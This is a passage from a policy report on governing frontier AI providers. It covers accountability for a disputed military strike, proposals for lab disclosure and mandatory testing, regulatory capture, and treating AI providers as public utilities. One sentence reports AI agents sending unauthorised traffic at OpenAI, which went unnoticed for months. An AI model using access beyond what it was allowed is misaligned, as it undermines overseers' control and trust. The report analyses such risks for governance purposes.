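Amodei said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026). This is probably true, since Anthropic can't see the department's requests. The company could explain how well Claude reads intelligence reports in tests, but not what an analyst asked it that morning. Palantir should know how Maven turns data into a recommendation and whether it warns users that an image is old. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The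 military can find out who approved the strike and what they checked, but it had not published its inquiry by 26 November (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

When so many people contribute to a decision that no one can fairly be blamed for all of it, each can truthfully point to someone else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision at Minab. He may well be right, but a person can approve a target without having time to check it. According to Erfan, the military relied on AI for work that once took human analysts hours. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer thinks the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. A nurse who confirms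 200 triage proposals in a shift may also lack time to check them, though far less is at stake in each one.

The dispute with the Pentagon also gave providers a reason not to ask how the military uses their models. In his memo, Michael faulted Anthropic because one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already assured the department that the company did not object to that use.

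An outside investigator would need a single record of the recommendation, from the data that went into Maven to the order to fire, and the right to question all three organisations about it. Wang's proposal for a portable record of each AI action would supply something like this. Congress could act as the forum, because it has committees that can read classified material and compel witnesses. The UN mission could investigate and pass judgement but had no power to impose a penalty.

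### What laboratories could publish now

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the people who control AI rather than on the technology. It proposes that laboratories, investors, governments and deployers each answer three questions in public. The first is who inside the organisation can stop a system and who answers for approving it. The second is which outsiders check the decision and what they can do if they disagree. The third is what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it. Under this proposal, an adequate answer contains a name, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop the system that someone has used or tested, and an organisation that has never stopped anything should admit it.

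For now, the paper asks laboratories only to publish four things:

- A governance map, which lists who holds the power to stop a system, who can override them, and who must hear about an override.
- A register of important decisions, written before anyone acts on them. The public version would name the person who decided and state whether anyone had objected, while the evidence and the objectors' names would stay confidential.
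- Two measurements for each new generation of models, the time it took to build and the time an independent team took to check it.
- A rule, set in advance, for which checks the laboratory must complete before its next major step.

Comparing the two measurements could show a growing backlog. If a laboratory built a model every four months and one team needed six months to check each, the third model would be ready before the team had finished checking the second. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as a measure of safety, because the length of a review does not show how good it is. They cite an incident at OpenAI in which engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

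A laboratory could publish all this without slowing down or revealing how its models work, so it would lose little by going first. The paper supports this gradual approach with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, and finds that almost every one began as a single rule. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a single rule that led nowhere would be less likely to make the list.

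Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a record alone provides only answerability, meaning an explanation without consequences. Their next step would therefore be a contract giving an independent supervisor the power to halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. All the laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no laboratory paid its own supervisor. A law would eventually make the arrangement permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but these evaluators can't stop a release.

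The most useful proposal for the hospital group may be to give each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, an expiry date and only the permissions it needs. If the manager who set up an agent to send records to insurers left the hospital, the agent would stop unless someone else took responsibility for it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for the most dangerous capabilities should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models or uses. They suggest covering a company when its total annual spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

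The main alternative is a threshold based on the computing used to train a model. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 set it at 10²⁶ operations. Before the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Such models perform better when given more time to work on an answer, which a training threshold does not account for. It is also unclear what counts as training. If a run fails halfway and restarts, regulators in different states could disagree on whether to count the repeated work. The bill's threshold would also have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that a regulator would most want to examine.

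Rules based on uses have a different drawback, because they place the burden of compliance on customers. The hospital group would have to assess a triage model that it can't inspect, and so would every other hospital that bought the model. A regulator that oversees the AI company could examine the model once for all of them. It could also look at issues that aren't specific to one model, such as whether an employee could sabotage the laboratory's safety systems.

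But a spending threshold can miss capable companies too. A company that copies a frontier model cheaply might stay below the threshold, and the regulator may have no power over a foreign developer of open-weight models. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the regulator should require of the companies it covers. They present the first task as learning more about the risks, which makes sense because there is no agreed way to measure them yet.

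### Mandatory tests and the power to block a release

Anthropic had supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now clear enough to go further and impose binding rules. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers.

Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The tester could be a public agency or a private firm that the government authorised and inspected. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

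This would meet every part of Bovens's definition. The provider would have to submit its model to a body that could judge it and stop its release. But the proposal would do little for the hospital group's everyday problems. A model could pass all four tests and still misjudge chest pain, and the tests do not cover prices or the notice a provider gives before retiring a version. They also would not have settled who was responsible for Minab.

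Amodei wants the law to restrict the blocking power to the four risks and to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Those protections matter to customers as well as providers. In the June suspension of two Claude models, the Commerce Department acted by private letter and gave customers no hearing. If a statute set out the grounds for blocking a model and required written reasons, a court could check the decision against those grounds.

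The proposal relies on a computing threshold, which could miss strong models, as the one in SB 1047 would have. Combining Amodei's tests with Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would avoid this, because the law could then require tests of any major model from a company that spends enough.

### A new agency

Existing American regulators each oversee only part of a provider's business. A health regulator oversees the triage tool and a bank regulator the lending tool, though both may run on the same model. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate committee an agency that would license AI systems above a certain scale and withdraw the licence of any company that broke safety standards. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body with licensing powers. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt had suggested a similar agency in *An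 FDA for Algorithms* (2017), modelled on the one that approves medicines.

A single agency could hire people who understand frontier models and keep them on staff long enough to compare one generation of models with the next. It could also collect complaints. If forty hospitals reported that a new version ranked chest pain differently, the agency might see a pattern that no hospital could see alone, and it would have the standing to question the provider.

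It would take time to build. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and took over staff and powers from existing agencies. The government would also have to compete for specialists with some of the best-paying companies in the world. It could need fewer specialists if it authorised private testers, but it would still have to judge whether the testers were any good.

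An agency that ran safety tests and issued licences to operate would also decide who could enter the market. People are most suspicious of this part of the proposal.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This is called regulatory capture, and it doesn't require bribery. Suppose a rule that keeps out new AI providers lets the existing ones charge 5% more. A hospital group that pays $2 million a year for AI would lose $100,000, which would hardly justify hiring a lobbyist to oppose the rule. If 10,000 customers each lost that much, the providers would gain $1 billion a year and could afford to hire many lobbyists to defend it.

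Stigler thought that established firms especially valued control over the entry of new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. A safety test could have a similar but milder effect. If testing a model cost $20 million, Anthropic would spend about 0.02% of its annual revenue on each test, while a start-up with revenue of $200 million would spend 10%.

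David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. A month later Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Meta, argued that warnings like Anthropic's would lead to rules that destroyed open-weight models. Anthropic intends to back Amodei's proposal with substantial funding, which gives these critics more to object to. A company that pays to promote a law that it will be tested under deserves close scrutiny, even if the law is good.

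Sacks and LeCun may be wrong about the motive. Anthropic's relations with the federal government in 2026 give little sign that the company had captured it. But Stigler's argument doesn't depend on motive. A rule that its supporters sincerely want for safety can still protect them from competition, which gives them good reason to keep it.

Aviation provides evidence for both sides. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over entry and fares but kept the FAA's safety rules, which shows that a government can keep strict tests without protecting established companies. However, the FAA let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the case to show what can happen when a supervisor depends on the company it supervises. They suggest asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays their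 pension.

A law could make capture less likely in several ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would exempt small companies, although a newcomer would face the full cost as it approached the frontier. A levy on all large providers could pay for the tests, so no tester depended on one client. The agency could publish its reasons whenever it overruled its own experts. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that capture is a matter of degree and that many regulators resist it, so the risk of capture is a reason to design an agency carefully but not enough reason to do without one.

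Politicians can also misuse a regulator. Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and it did so with a statute that Congress had written for saboteurs. An agency with power over every frontier release would make it easier for a president with a grudge to punish a company. Commissioners with fixed terms might help, if the courts let them stay independent. But the danger would remain without an agency, because the Defense and Commerce departments have already shown how much they can do on their own.

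### Where legislation stands after the elections

At the start of December 2026, mandatory federal tests and a statutory power to block releases were still proposals. Amodei lists transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which make developers disclose safety information. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its law, SB 53, such as failing to publish safety procedures or follow them. Anthropic currently takes in $1 million of revenue about every six and a half minutes. SB 53 gives nobody the power to approve or reject a model before release.

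Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Neither needs the president's signature, so committees could start questioning providers, integrators and the Defense Department well before any new statute passes.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before the elections. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. A signature is possible, since the administration issued an executive order earlier in 2026 that Amodei welcomed as a small step towards a greater role for government. Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law should replace the existing state laws.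 A weak federal law that replaced them could leave providers with fewer duties than they have now.

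## Treating AI providers as public utilities

A public utility is a business, often private, whose customers depend on it so heavily that the law regulates whom it serves, on what terms and sometimes at what price. Public utility law deals with the kind of problem that Amodei's proposed safety tests would not prevent, such as an AI provider doubling the price it charges a hospital group or closing the group's account.

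### What makes a business a utility

Utility law long predates electric power. According to Sitaraman, it has covered wharves, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawmakers and judges decided what counted as a utility by analogy, and Sitaraman compares the result to a family resemblance. Utilities tend to supply an input to many other activities, sell a service rather than goods, and face limited competition.

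Frontier models are clearly an input. The hospital group uses one for triage, and software start-ups depend on them even more. Nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 intake of the start-up programme Y Combinator were built around AI from the beginning (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*). Nearly all of them relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

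Sellers of services can charge customers different prices more easily than sellers of goods, because services are hard to resell. If a mill charges one baker less for flour than another, the favoured baker can buy extra and sell it on. A farmer who gets a cheap railway journey can't pass it to a neighbour, so the railway can charge each of them a different price. API access is similar, because the provider can close the account of a customer who resells it without permission. An open-weight model is more like flour, since anyone who has the file can copy it.

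Competition among AI providers is limited in some respects. Menlo estimates that three companies received 88% of what businesses spent on API access in 2025 and 95% in 2026. Sitaraman also counts functional monopolies as limited competition. In these, a customer has several possible suppliers but only one practical one, often because switching is so expensive. That description fits the hospital group's triage, which would cost $5 million to refit, better than its record-keeping. Network effects limit competition less, because AI providers don't need to connect with each other as postal services in neighbouring countries do, and a model gains little from having more users.

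Goldstein and Salib add that people like different things about Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, so several companies could survive even if one could serve everyone more cheaply. This makes a monopoly less likely, though companies can also overcharge customers with strong preferences more easily. Frontier models seem to belong in Sitaraman's family of public utilities when they are used for jobs like triage, but the case for treating them as utilities is weak where an open model will do.

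American public utility law began with *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), in which the Supreme Court upheld a state law that capped what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen warehouses and agreed their prices each year. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that they could "take toll from all who pass". The Court didn't ask whether one warehouse could have served Chicago more cheaply than fourteen, so AI providers could qualify as utilities even if Goldstein and Salib are right that AI is not a natural monopoly. In 1934, in a case about the price of milk, the Court stopped limiting price regulation to a closed class of businesses. Congress could therefore regulate AI prices without first proving that AI is a utility, and its main decision is which duties to impose.

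### Serving all comers

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) notes that English courts required innkeepers to accept travellers by the fourteenth century. American railways later had a similar duty, called common carriage, to serve everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A railway could refuse dangerous freight, but it could not refuse a shipper in order to hurt that shipper's business.

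AI providers have no such duty, as Windsurf found in 2025. Its coding tool ran on one of Anthropic's models by default. In early May, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose access to Claude 3 Sonnet models within five days. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and Anthropic also sold its own coding tool. Some frustrated Windsurf users left for competitors. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

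Anthropic also said that it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. This is a fair concern when chips are scarce, and a duty to serve would need a rule for deciding which customers go without. When railways ran short of coal wagons, federal regulators made them share the wagons among mines without favouritism. Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a bill that would forbid a provider from favouring its own affiliates when computing capacity is short.

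A broad duty to serve could also prevent providers from refusing uses that many people would want them to refuse. A railway can't decline lawful freight because its owners disapprove of it. If AI providers had the same duty, Anthropic would have had little basis for refusing to let the Defense Department use Claude for autonomous killing, provided the use was lawful. Ramzanali and Rajan's narrower bill prohibits unreasonable differences in how a provider treats similar customers, so a provider could still ban a use if it banned it for everyone.

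### Equal treatment

Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* describes how railways secretly gave preferential rates to big companies such as Standard Oil. Standard Oil's rivals could still send their oil by rail, but at prices that made it hard to compete. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned such discrimination and made railways publish their rates. Secret rebates continued, so in 1903 Congress strengthened the law and extended the penalties to shippers who accepted them.

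AI providers could discriminate in ways that are harder to detect than a rebate, such as answering some customers more slowly, allowing them fewer requests or giving them new versions late. Ramzanali and Rajan's bill covers all of these practices as well as price. It would also stop a provider from favouring companies in which it has invested, such as Harvey, a legal software firm backed by OpenAI's start-up fund. OpenAI could still sell a faster service at a higher price, but it could not offer that service to Harvey and refuse it to a similar firm. It would also have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

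Ramzanali and Rajan prefer an act of Congress to a Federal Trade Commission rule, which would face lawsuits, or to antitrust cases against one provider at a time. The history of net neutrality supports this preference. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules requiring broadband companies to treat internet traffic equally in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025. But a statute would be unusual, because no one has brought a new industry under utility law in decades, according to Tech Policy Press. A March 2026 paper listed in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* includes utility-style rules among reforms for Congress to consider after a crash in AI investment, when they might have more support.

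### Whether Fable and Mythos customers are alike

Anthropic already treats two groups of customers differently. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and cost the same, from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. The difference is small for much ordinary work. On a test of scientific tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The difference would probably matter much more to someone looking for weaknesses in a hospital's network.

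Under Ramzanali and Rajan's bill, whether Anthropic could lawfully give the two groups different versions would depend largely on whether the groups are "similarly situated". Utility law has long let companies treat customers differently if some are more costly or dangerous to serve. A hospital's security team and an anonymous stranger might both ask a model to write an attack on the same software, the stranger in order to use it on the hospital. The provider can't tell them apart without checking who they are, so the groups are not similarly situated and the two versions are justified in principle. But applicants who offer the same proof should then get the same access.

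Anthropic has moved closer to that rule. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in June the company gave Mythos 5 to users who already had an earlier version. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for access under published criteria. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, which also apply to some of its other models.

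| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test a system's defences | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

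The hospital group could apply for Defense Access, although a small hospital with one technician might struggle to meet the security requirements. Some criteria could also treat applicants differently even though they pose much the same risk. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year. Two qualified testers who left a large firm last spring to start their own would have to wait, even if their former employer had already been approved. Anthropic could reasonably reply that criminals can easily set up a new company. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a foreign power company might have to satisfy both.

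It is harder to judge whether Anthropic treats competitors fairly. Its own product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2. Other security companies need separate approval for each service they build on the programme's models, and they can't yet offer one in which customers prompt the model directly. If Claude Security follows the same restrictions, competitors are on equal terms in this respect. If it doesn't, Anthropic is giving itself the kind of advantage that Ramzanali and Rajan want to prohibit, since their bill covers a provider's own applications.

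Safeguards can protect a provider's business as well as the public. Axios reported that Fable 5 passed certain requests to weaker models, including requests related to distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers. Restricting distillation can serve safety, because the copy might lack the original's safeguards, but it also makes it harder for competitors to catch up. A regulator would have to decide how much of the restriction could be justified on safety grounds.

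Ramzanali and Rajan intend to make an exception for security risks, but their draft bill says only that providers aren't required to guard against malicious activity, not that they may treat customers differently because of it. This should be easy to fix. Anthropic's terms have a different weakness, because they let the company narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies. An independent appeal would help a hospital that lost access by mistake, and Anthropic could still suspend a suspicious account during the appeal.

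### Reasonable prices

Some electricity companies wanted price regulation. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, proposed in 1898 that state commissions should set prices and protect each company from competitors. New York and Wisconsin created commissions in 1907, and most states had one by 1920. Insull's enthusiasm is one reason critics associate utility law with regulatory capture.

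A commission usually starts from the company's costs:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + return × asset base

Operating cost includes wages and power. Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over its useful life. The asset base is the investment the company has not yet recovered through depreciation, and the return is the percentage investors may earn on it. The commission then sets prices that should bring in the allowed revenue.

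Suppose a provider has operating costs of $8 billion a year and has just bought $20 billion of chips, on which it is allowed to earn 8%, or $1.6 billion. If the chips last four years, depreciation is $5 billion a year and the allowed revenue is $14.6 billion. The table shows how the first year's figures change with the life of the chips, assuming the hospital group's $2 million bill rises and falls with allowed revenue.

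| Chip life | Depreciation | Return | Allowed revenue | Hospital group's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $10.0bn | $1.6bn | $19.6bn | $2.7m |
| Four years | $5.0bn | $1.6bn | $14.6bn | $2.0m |
| Six years | $3.3bn | $1.6bn | $12.9bn | $1.8m |

The commission would have to guess how long the chips will be worth using, which may be much less than how long they will work. If it chose six years and newer chips made them obsolete after four, the provider would not have recovered about $6.7 billion of their cost. If it chose two years, customers in those years would pay for chips that later customers could use for almost nothing. A two-year error matters much less for a power station, which can run for forty years.

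It is even less clear how to treat research spending. Electricity commissions let companies charge customers only for prudent spending, and in the 1980s several states refused to make customers pay for billions of dollars spent on nuclear plants. A frontier laboratory spends heavily on experiments that fail. If a commission disallowed that spending, the laboratory would try fewer ideas, but if it allowed all of it, the laboratory would have little reason to be careful with customers' money.

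Regulation may also have done little to lower electricity prices. In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared prices in US states with and without regulatory commissions in the industry's early decades and found no clear effect.

### Why a regulated provider might buy too many chips

Also in 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that the formula can reward waste. If a commission allows a return of 8% and the company can raise money at 6%, the company gains two cents a year on every dollar in its asset base. It recovers its operating costs but earns nothing on them, so it has a reason to buy equipment it doesn't need.

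If the provider bought another $5 billion of chips with a four-year life and left them idle, its customers would in the first year pay an extra $1.25 billion for depreciation and $0.4 billion for the provider's return on investment, and the provider would gain another $100 million. If its engineers had instead found a way to serve the same customers with half the original chips, customers would have saved $3.3 billion in the first year, but the provider would have gained $200 million instead of $400 million.

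In Averch and Johnson's model, the company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar's worth adds only this much to yearly revenue, after depreciation:

r − (λ/(1 − λ)) × (s − r)

Here r is the cost of raising money, s is the allowed return, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the extra profit the company would make from each extra dollar of allowed return. An unregulated company would stop buying chips when the last dollar spent on them earned r. With r at 6%, s at 8% and λ at 0.5, the regulated company keeps buying until the last dollar brings in only four cents a year, although raising that dollar costs six cents a year.

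This incentive would be especially harmful in AI, where much of the recent progress has come from using chips better. Providers also rent a lot of their computing power. Rent counts as an operating cost, so the formula would encourage them to buy chips even if renting were cheaper. But the incentive exists only when the allowed return is above the cost of raising money. Economists have also found mixed evidence that American electricity companies overbuilt.

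A price cap gives a company a reason to cut costs, because it keeps whatever it saves. When Britain privatised British Telecom in 1984, the government required a group of its prices to fall by 3% a year relative to inflation. For AI, the required rate would be hard to choose. Mozilla estimates that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixty-fold in 45 months, or by roughly two-thirds a year. If a commission had required cuts of 50% a year over those 45 months, the cap would have ended at more than four times the market price, too high to protect customers. If it had required cuts of 80% a year, the cap would have ended at about a seventh of the market price, and providers might have stopped selling.

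Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares AI models to electric infrastructure. Unlike a unit of electricity, however, a million tokens may vary in quality from one year to the next. A provider could comply with a cap on token prices by reducing the work the model does on each answer. A utility commission would therefore have to regulate quality as well as price, and would need a way to detect, for example, a slight decline in a hospital group's AI triage.

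### Keeping the service running

Utilities usually can't stop serving their customers without permission. From 1920, American railways needed federal approval to close a line. This protected towns that had no other transport, but it also made railways keep running lines that hardly anyone used. This requirement, price controls and competition from lorries together weakened the industry, and its largest company, Penn Central, went bankrupt in 1970.

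A similar duty for AI providers could give every critical customer the long notice period that the hospital group would otherwise have to negotiate in its contract. The duty would need a time limit so that one slow hospital couldn't make a provider keep an obsolete model running for years.

Price rules can interrupt a service. After California restructured its electricity market in the late 1990s, its big utilities had to buy power at unregulated wholesale prices and sell it at frozen retail prices. Wholesale prices soared in 2000, partly because traders manipulated the market. The state had blackouts, and Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the largest utilities, filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

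A commission that capped the price of models but not of chips or cloud computing could put AI providers in the same position. Ramzanali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* considers cloud computing the more immediate economic concern, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of that market. Regulating the cloud first would also be simpler in one respect, because a regulator could define rented computing more easily than it could define a good answer from a model.

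### Reaching everyone

The share of American households with a telephone rose from 37% in 1940 to about 90% in 1970. This was partly because incomes rose and partly because AT&T, the regulated monopoly that ran most of the network, used long-distance revenue to keep local service cheap. By the early 1980s, its long-distance customers paid a share of the local network's costs that was about three times their share of its use. This subsidy depended on AT&T's monopoly, because customers had a reason to leave once competitors could sell long-distance calls without paying as much of it. Similarly, if only one of three competing AI providers had to overcharge banks to help rural hospitals, the banks would have a reason to switch to the other two.

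A duty on private companies may not be enough to reach customers who are expensive to serve. In 1935 about one American farm in ten had electricity. By the mid-1950s more than nine in ten did, largely because the federal government made low-interest loans to cooperatives that farmers set up to build their own lines.

A rural hospital with an internet connection can already buy a model at the same list price as a hospital in Chicago, but it may not have the $5 million needed to adapt the model to its triage. A duty to serve would not help with that cost, while a levy on all providers could. If the levy were 1% of revenue, Anthropic would pay about $810 million a year, enough to cover the cost for 162 hospital groups. Providers would probably pass some of the levy on to their customers, so the hospitals would pay for part of it themselves.

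### Whether price rules would slow innovation

Goldstein and Salib think that regulating price and quality would be a mistake even if AI were a natural monopoly. Under utility law, as they describe it, the government lets one firm dominate a market in exchange for controlling its prices and quality. This saves the cost of duplicate infrastructure, such as a second railway line, but it also puts officials in charge of innovation, because they have to set the standards or write the specifications on which firms bid. Goldstein and Salib expect officials to choose badly, as anyone would, since leading researchers disagree about what will work. In their view, the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

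AT&T's history offers mixed evidence on whether regulating a company as a utility slows innovation. Its Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, which shows that a regulated monopoly can do excellent research. Engineers there also described a cellular telephone network that year, but the first commercial one in the United States didn't open until 1983. The delay was partly technical, but AT&T also spent years waiting for the FCC to decide who could use the necessary radio frequencies.

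Narechania and Sitaraman argued in 2024 that regulation can increase innovation among the businesses that use AI models. A start-up has more reason to invest in a triage product if it knows its AI supplier can't cut it off or suddenly triple the price. They also reject the common objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that the industry's structure is fairly stable even though the models keep improving. Sitaraman has since added that utility law has taken several forms. It covered airlines, road haulage and banking, which had many competing firms, so Goldstein and Salib's bargain describes only one version of it.

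Ramzanali and Rajan also question how much frequent changes of leader should reassure customers. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for a few months after a major release. A provider could do lasting damage to a start-up in that time. Windsurf's users, for example, began leaving within weeks.

The telephone industry provides evidence for this side too. AT&T did not allow customters to attach other companies' devices to its network. It even objected to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece to keep calls private, and the FCC sided with AT&T in 1955. A court overturned that decision, and in 1968 the FCC let customers connect any device that did not harm the network. Independent makers of answering machines, fax machines and modems benefited, and officials did not have to choose which inventions to allow.

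Goldstein and Salib's argument is therefore strong against the price formula but much weaker against a duty to treat customers equally. They would probably reply that a provider will invest less if it has to supply its competitors, which could be true of some products. But most of a provider's sales are to customers that don't compete with it, such as hospitals and banks, so the duty should reduce investment much less than a price formula would.

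A government can drop most price controls on an industry and still hold its companies to other duties, as the United States did with railways. In 1980 Congress let railways set most of their own prices, and over the next two decades average rates fell by more than 40% after inflation. Railways still had to carry freight on reasonable request. Shippers could still challenge a price if they had no effective alternative and the price was at least 180% of the variable cost of carrying their freight.

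A similar rule could protect AI customers who can't easily leave. At a gross margin of 85%, a provider charges more than 600% of its variable cost, so nearly every customer would pass the cost test and most cases would depend on whether the customer had an alternative. The hospital group would have no case over record-keeping, because it can choose between several models for that. It might have a case over triage, at least until it had tested a second model. But a full railway rate case can take years and cost the shipper millions of dollars. A hospital group with a bill of $2 million could not afford that, and the provider would probably have retired the model before the case ended. The rule would help hospitals only if an arbitrator could settle disputes in weeks.

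## Separating providers from the markets that depend on them

A provider that competes with its own customers has an incentive to favour its own products, even if the law requires it to treat customers equally, so a regulator has to keep watching it. Lawmakers have sometimes removed that incentive by banning the owner of an essential input from competing with the businesses that buy it.

Suppose a small software firm sells triage screens to hospitals and runs them on a provider's model. The provider sets the firm's largest cost and can change its terms. It can also tell when the firm is growing, because the firm sends more requests. Providers generally promise not to train models on business customers' data without permission, but the size of the firm's bill alone shows that hospitals will pay for triage. The provider can then launch its own triage product and run it on the model at cost,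 while the firm pays a markup.

The hospital group might well save money at first, but it would lose later if the software firm closed and the provider raised its price, or if other firms saw what had happened and never built anything for hospitals.

### Providers in their customers' markets

The conflict is clearest in coding, where Anthropic sells Claude to toolmakers and competes with them through its own tool, Claude Code. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude and, about two months later, in August 2025, cut off OpenAI. It accused OpenAI's engineers of using Claude Code in breach of terms that bar customers from building competing services. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard practice.

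In January 2026 Anthropic stopped outside coding tools such as OpenCode from running on its flat-rate subscriptions, which cost heavy users far less than API access. Users could still run those tools at API prices, while Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, continued to work with the subscriptions. Anthropic said the outside tools produced unusual traffic that was hard to support.

Later that month, Anthropic released a legal plug-in that reviews contracts. Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell legal research, soon fell by more than a tenth in one day. Thomson Reuters had built some of its own legal software on Anthropic's Claude. Investors may have overreacted, and a new competitor is usually good for people who buy legal software. But the fall shows how seriously investors took the possibility that a supplier would become a rival.

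Meta, which trains its own models, barred other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 and was considering an emergency order requiring Meta to let them back in, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). This case is easier to judge than Anthropic's because an assistant barred from WhatsApp loses a way to reach its users, while a company that resells Claude can switch to another model.

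### Cloud companies that own part of a laboratory

Cloud companies have the same conflict with the AI developers they supply. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* describes the biggest cloud companies as supplying, buying from, competing with and investing in the firms that rent their computers. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic, rents computing to it, resells its models and trains models of its own. Amazon's researchers also wrote the report behind the June suspension.

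Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. A customer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic may therefore still send money to Microsoft.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission described how such deals work. The cloud company invests, and the laboratory has to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. The investor may also get a share of revenue, as well as sensitive information about the laboratory's technology and business. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator adds that the agency found cloud companies favoured large firms they had invested in over smaller start-ups when allocating scarce chips.

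These deals have also helped competition. Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly have caught up with Google without outside money and computing power, and cloud companies had both.

### Four remedies

Structural separation would bar the provider from selling triage products. A ban on self-preferencing, like the one in Ramzanali and Rajan's bill, would let the provider sell them but make it give the software firm the same terms as its own product. Compulsory interoperability would make it open the technical connections its own product uses, so that the firm's screen could do the same things. Compulsory data sharing would make it hand over information it has only because so many people use its service. That might include which of the model's proposals nurses tend to overrule, with patients' identifying details removed.

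Only separation removes the provider's motive for harming the software firm. It also costs the most if the two businesses work better together.

### Railways and telephones

By 1900 a few railways controlled most of Pennsylvania's anthracite coal, and they also carried the coal of independent mines. A railway could favour its own coal through its rates, or by sending wagons to its own mines when wagons were short. In 1906 Congress passed the commodities clause, which barred railways from carrying goods they had produced or owned from one state to another. It exempted timber, as well as supplies that a railway needed for its own use.

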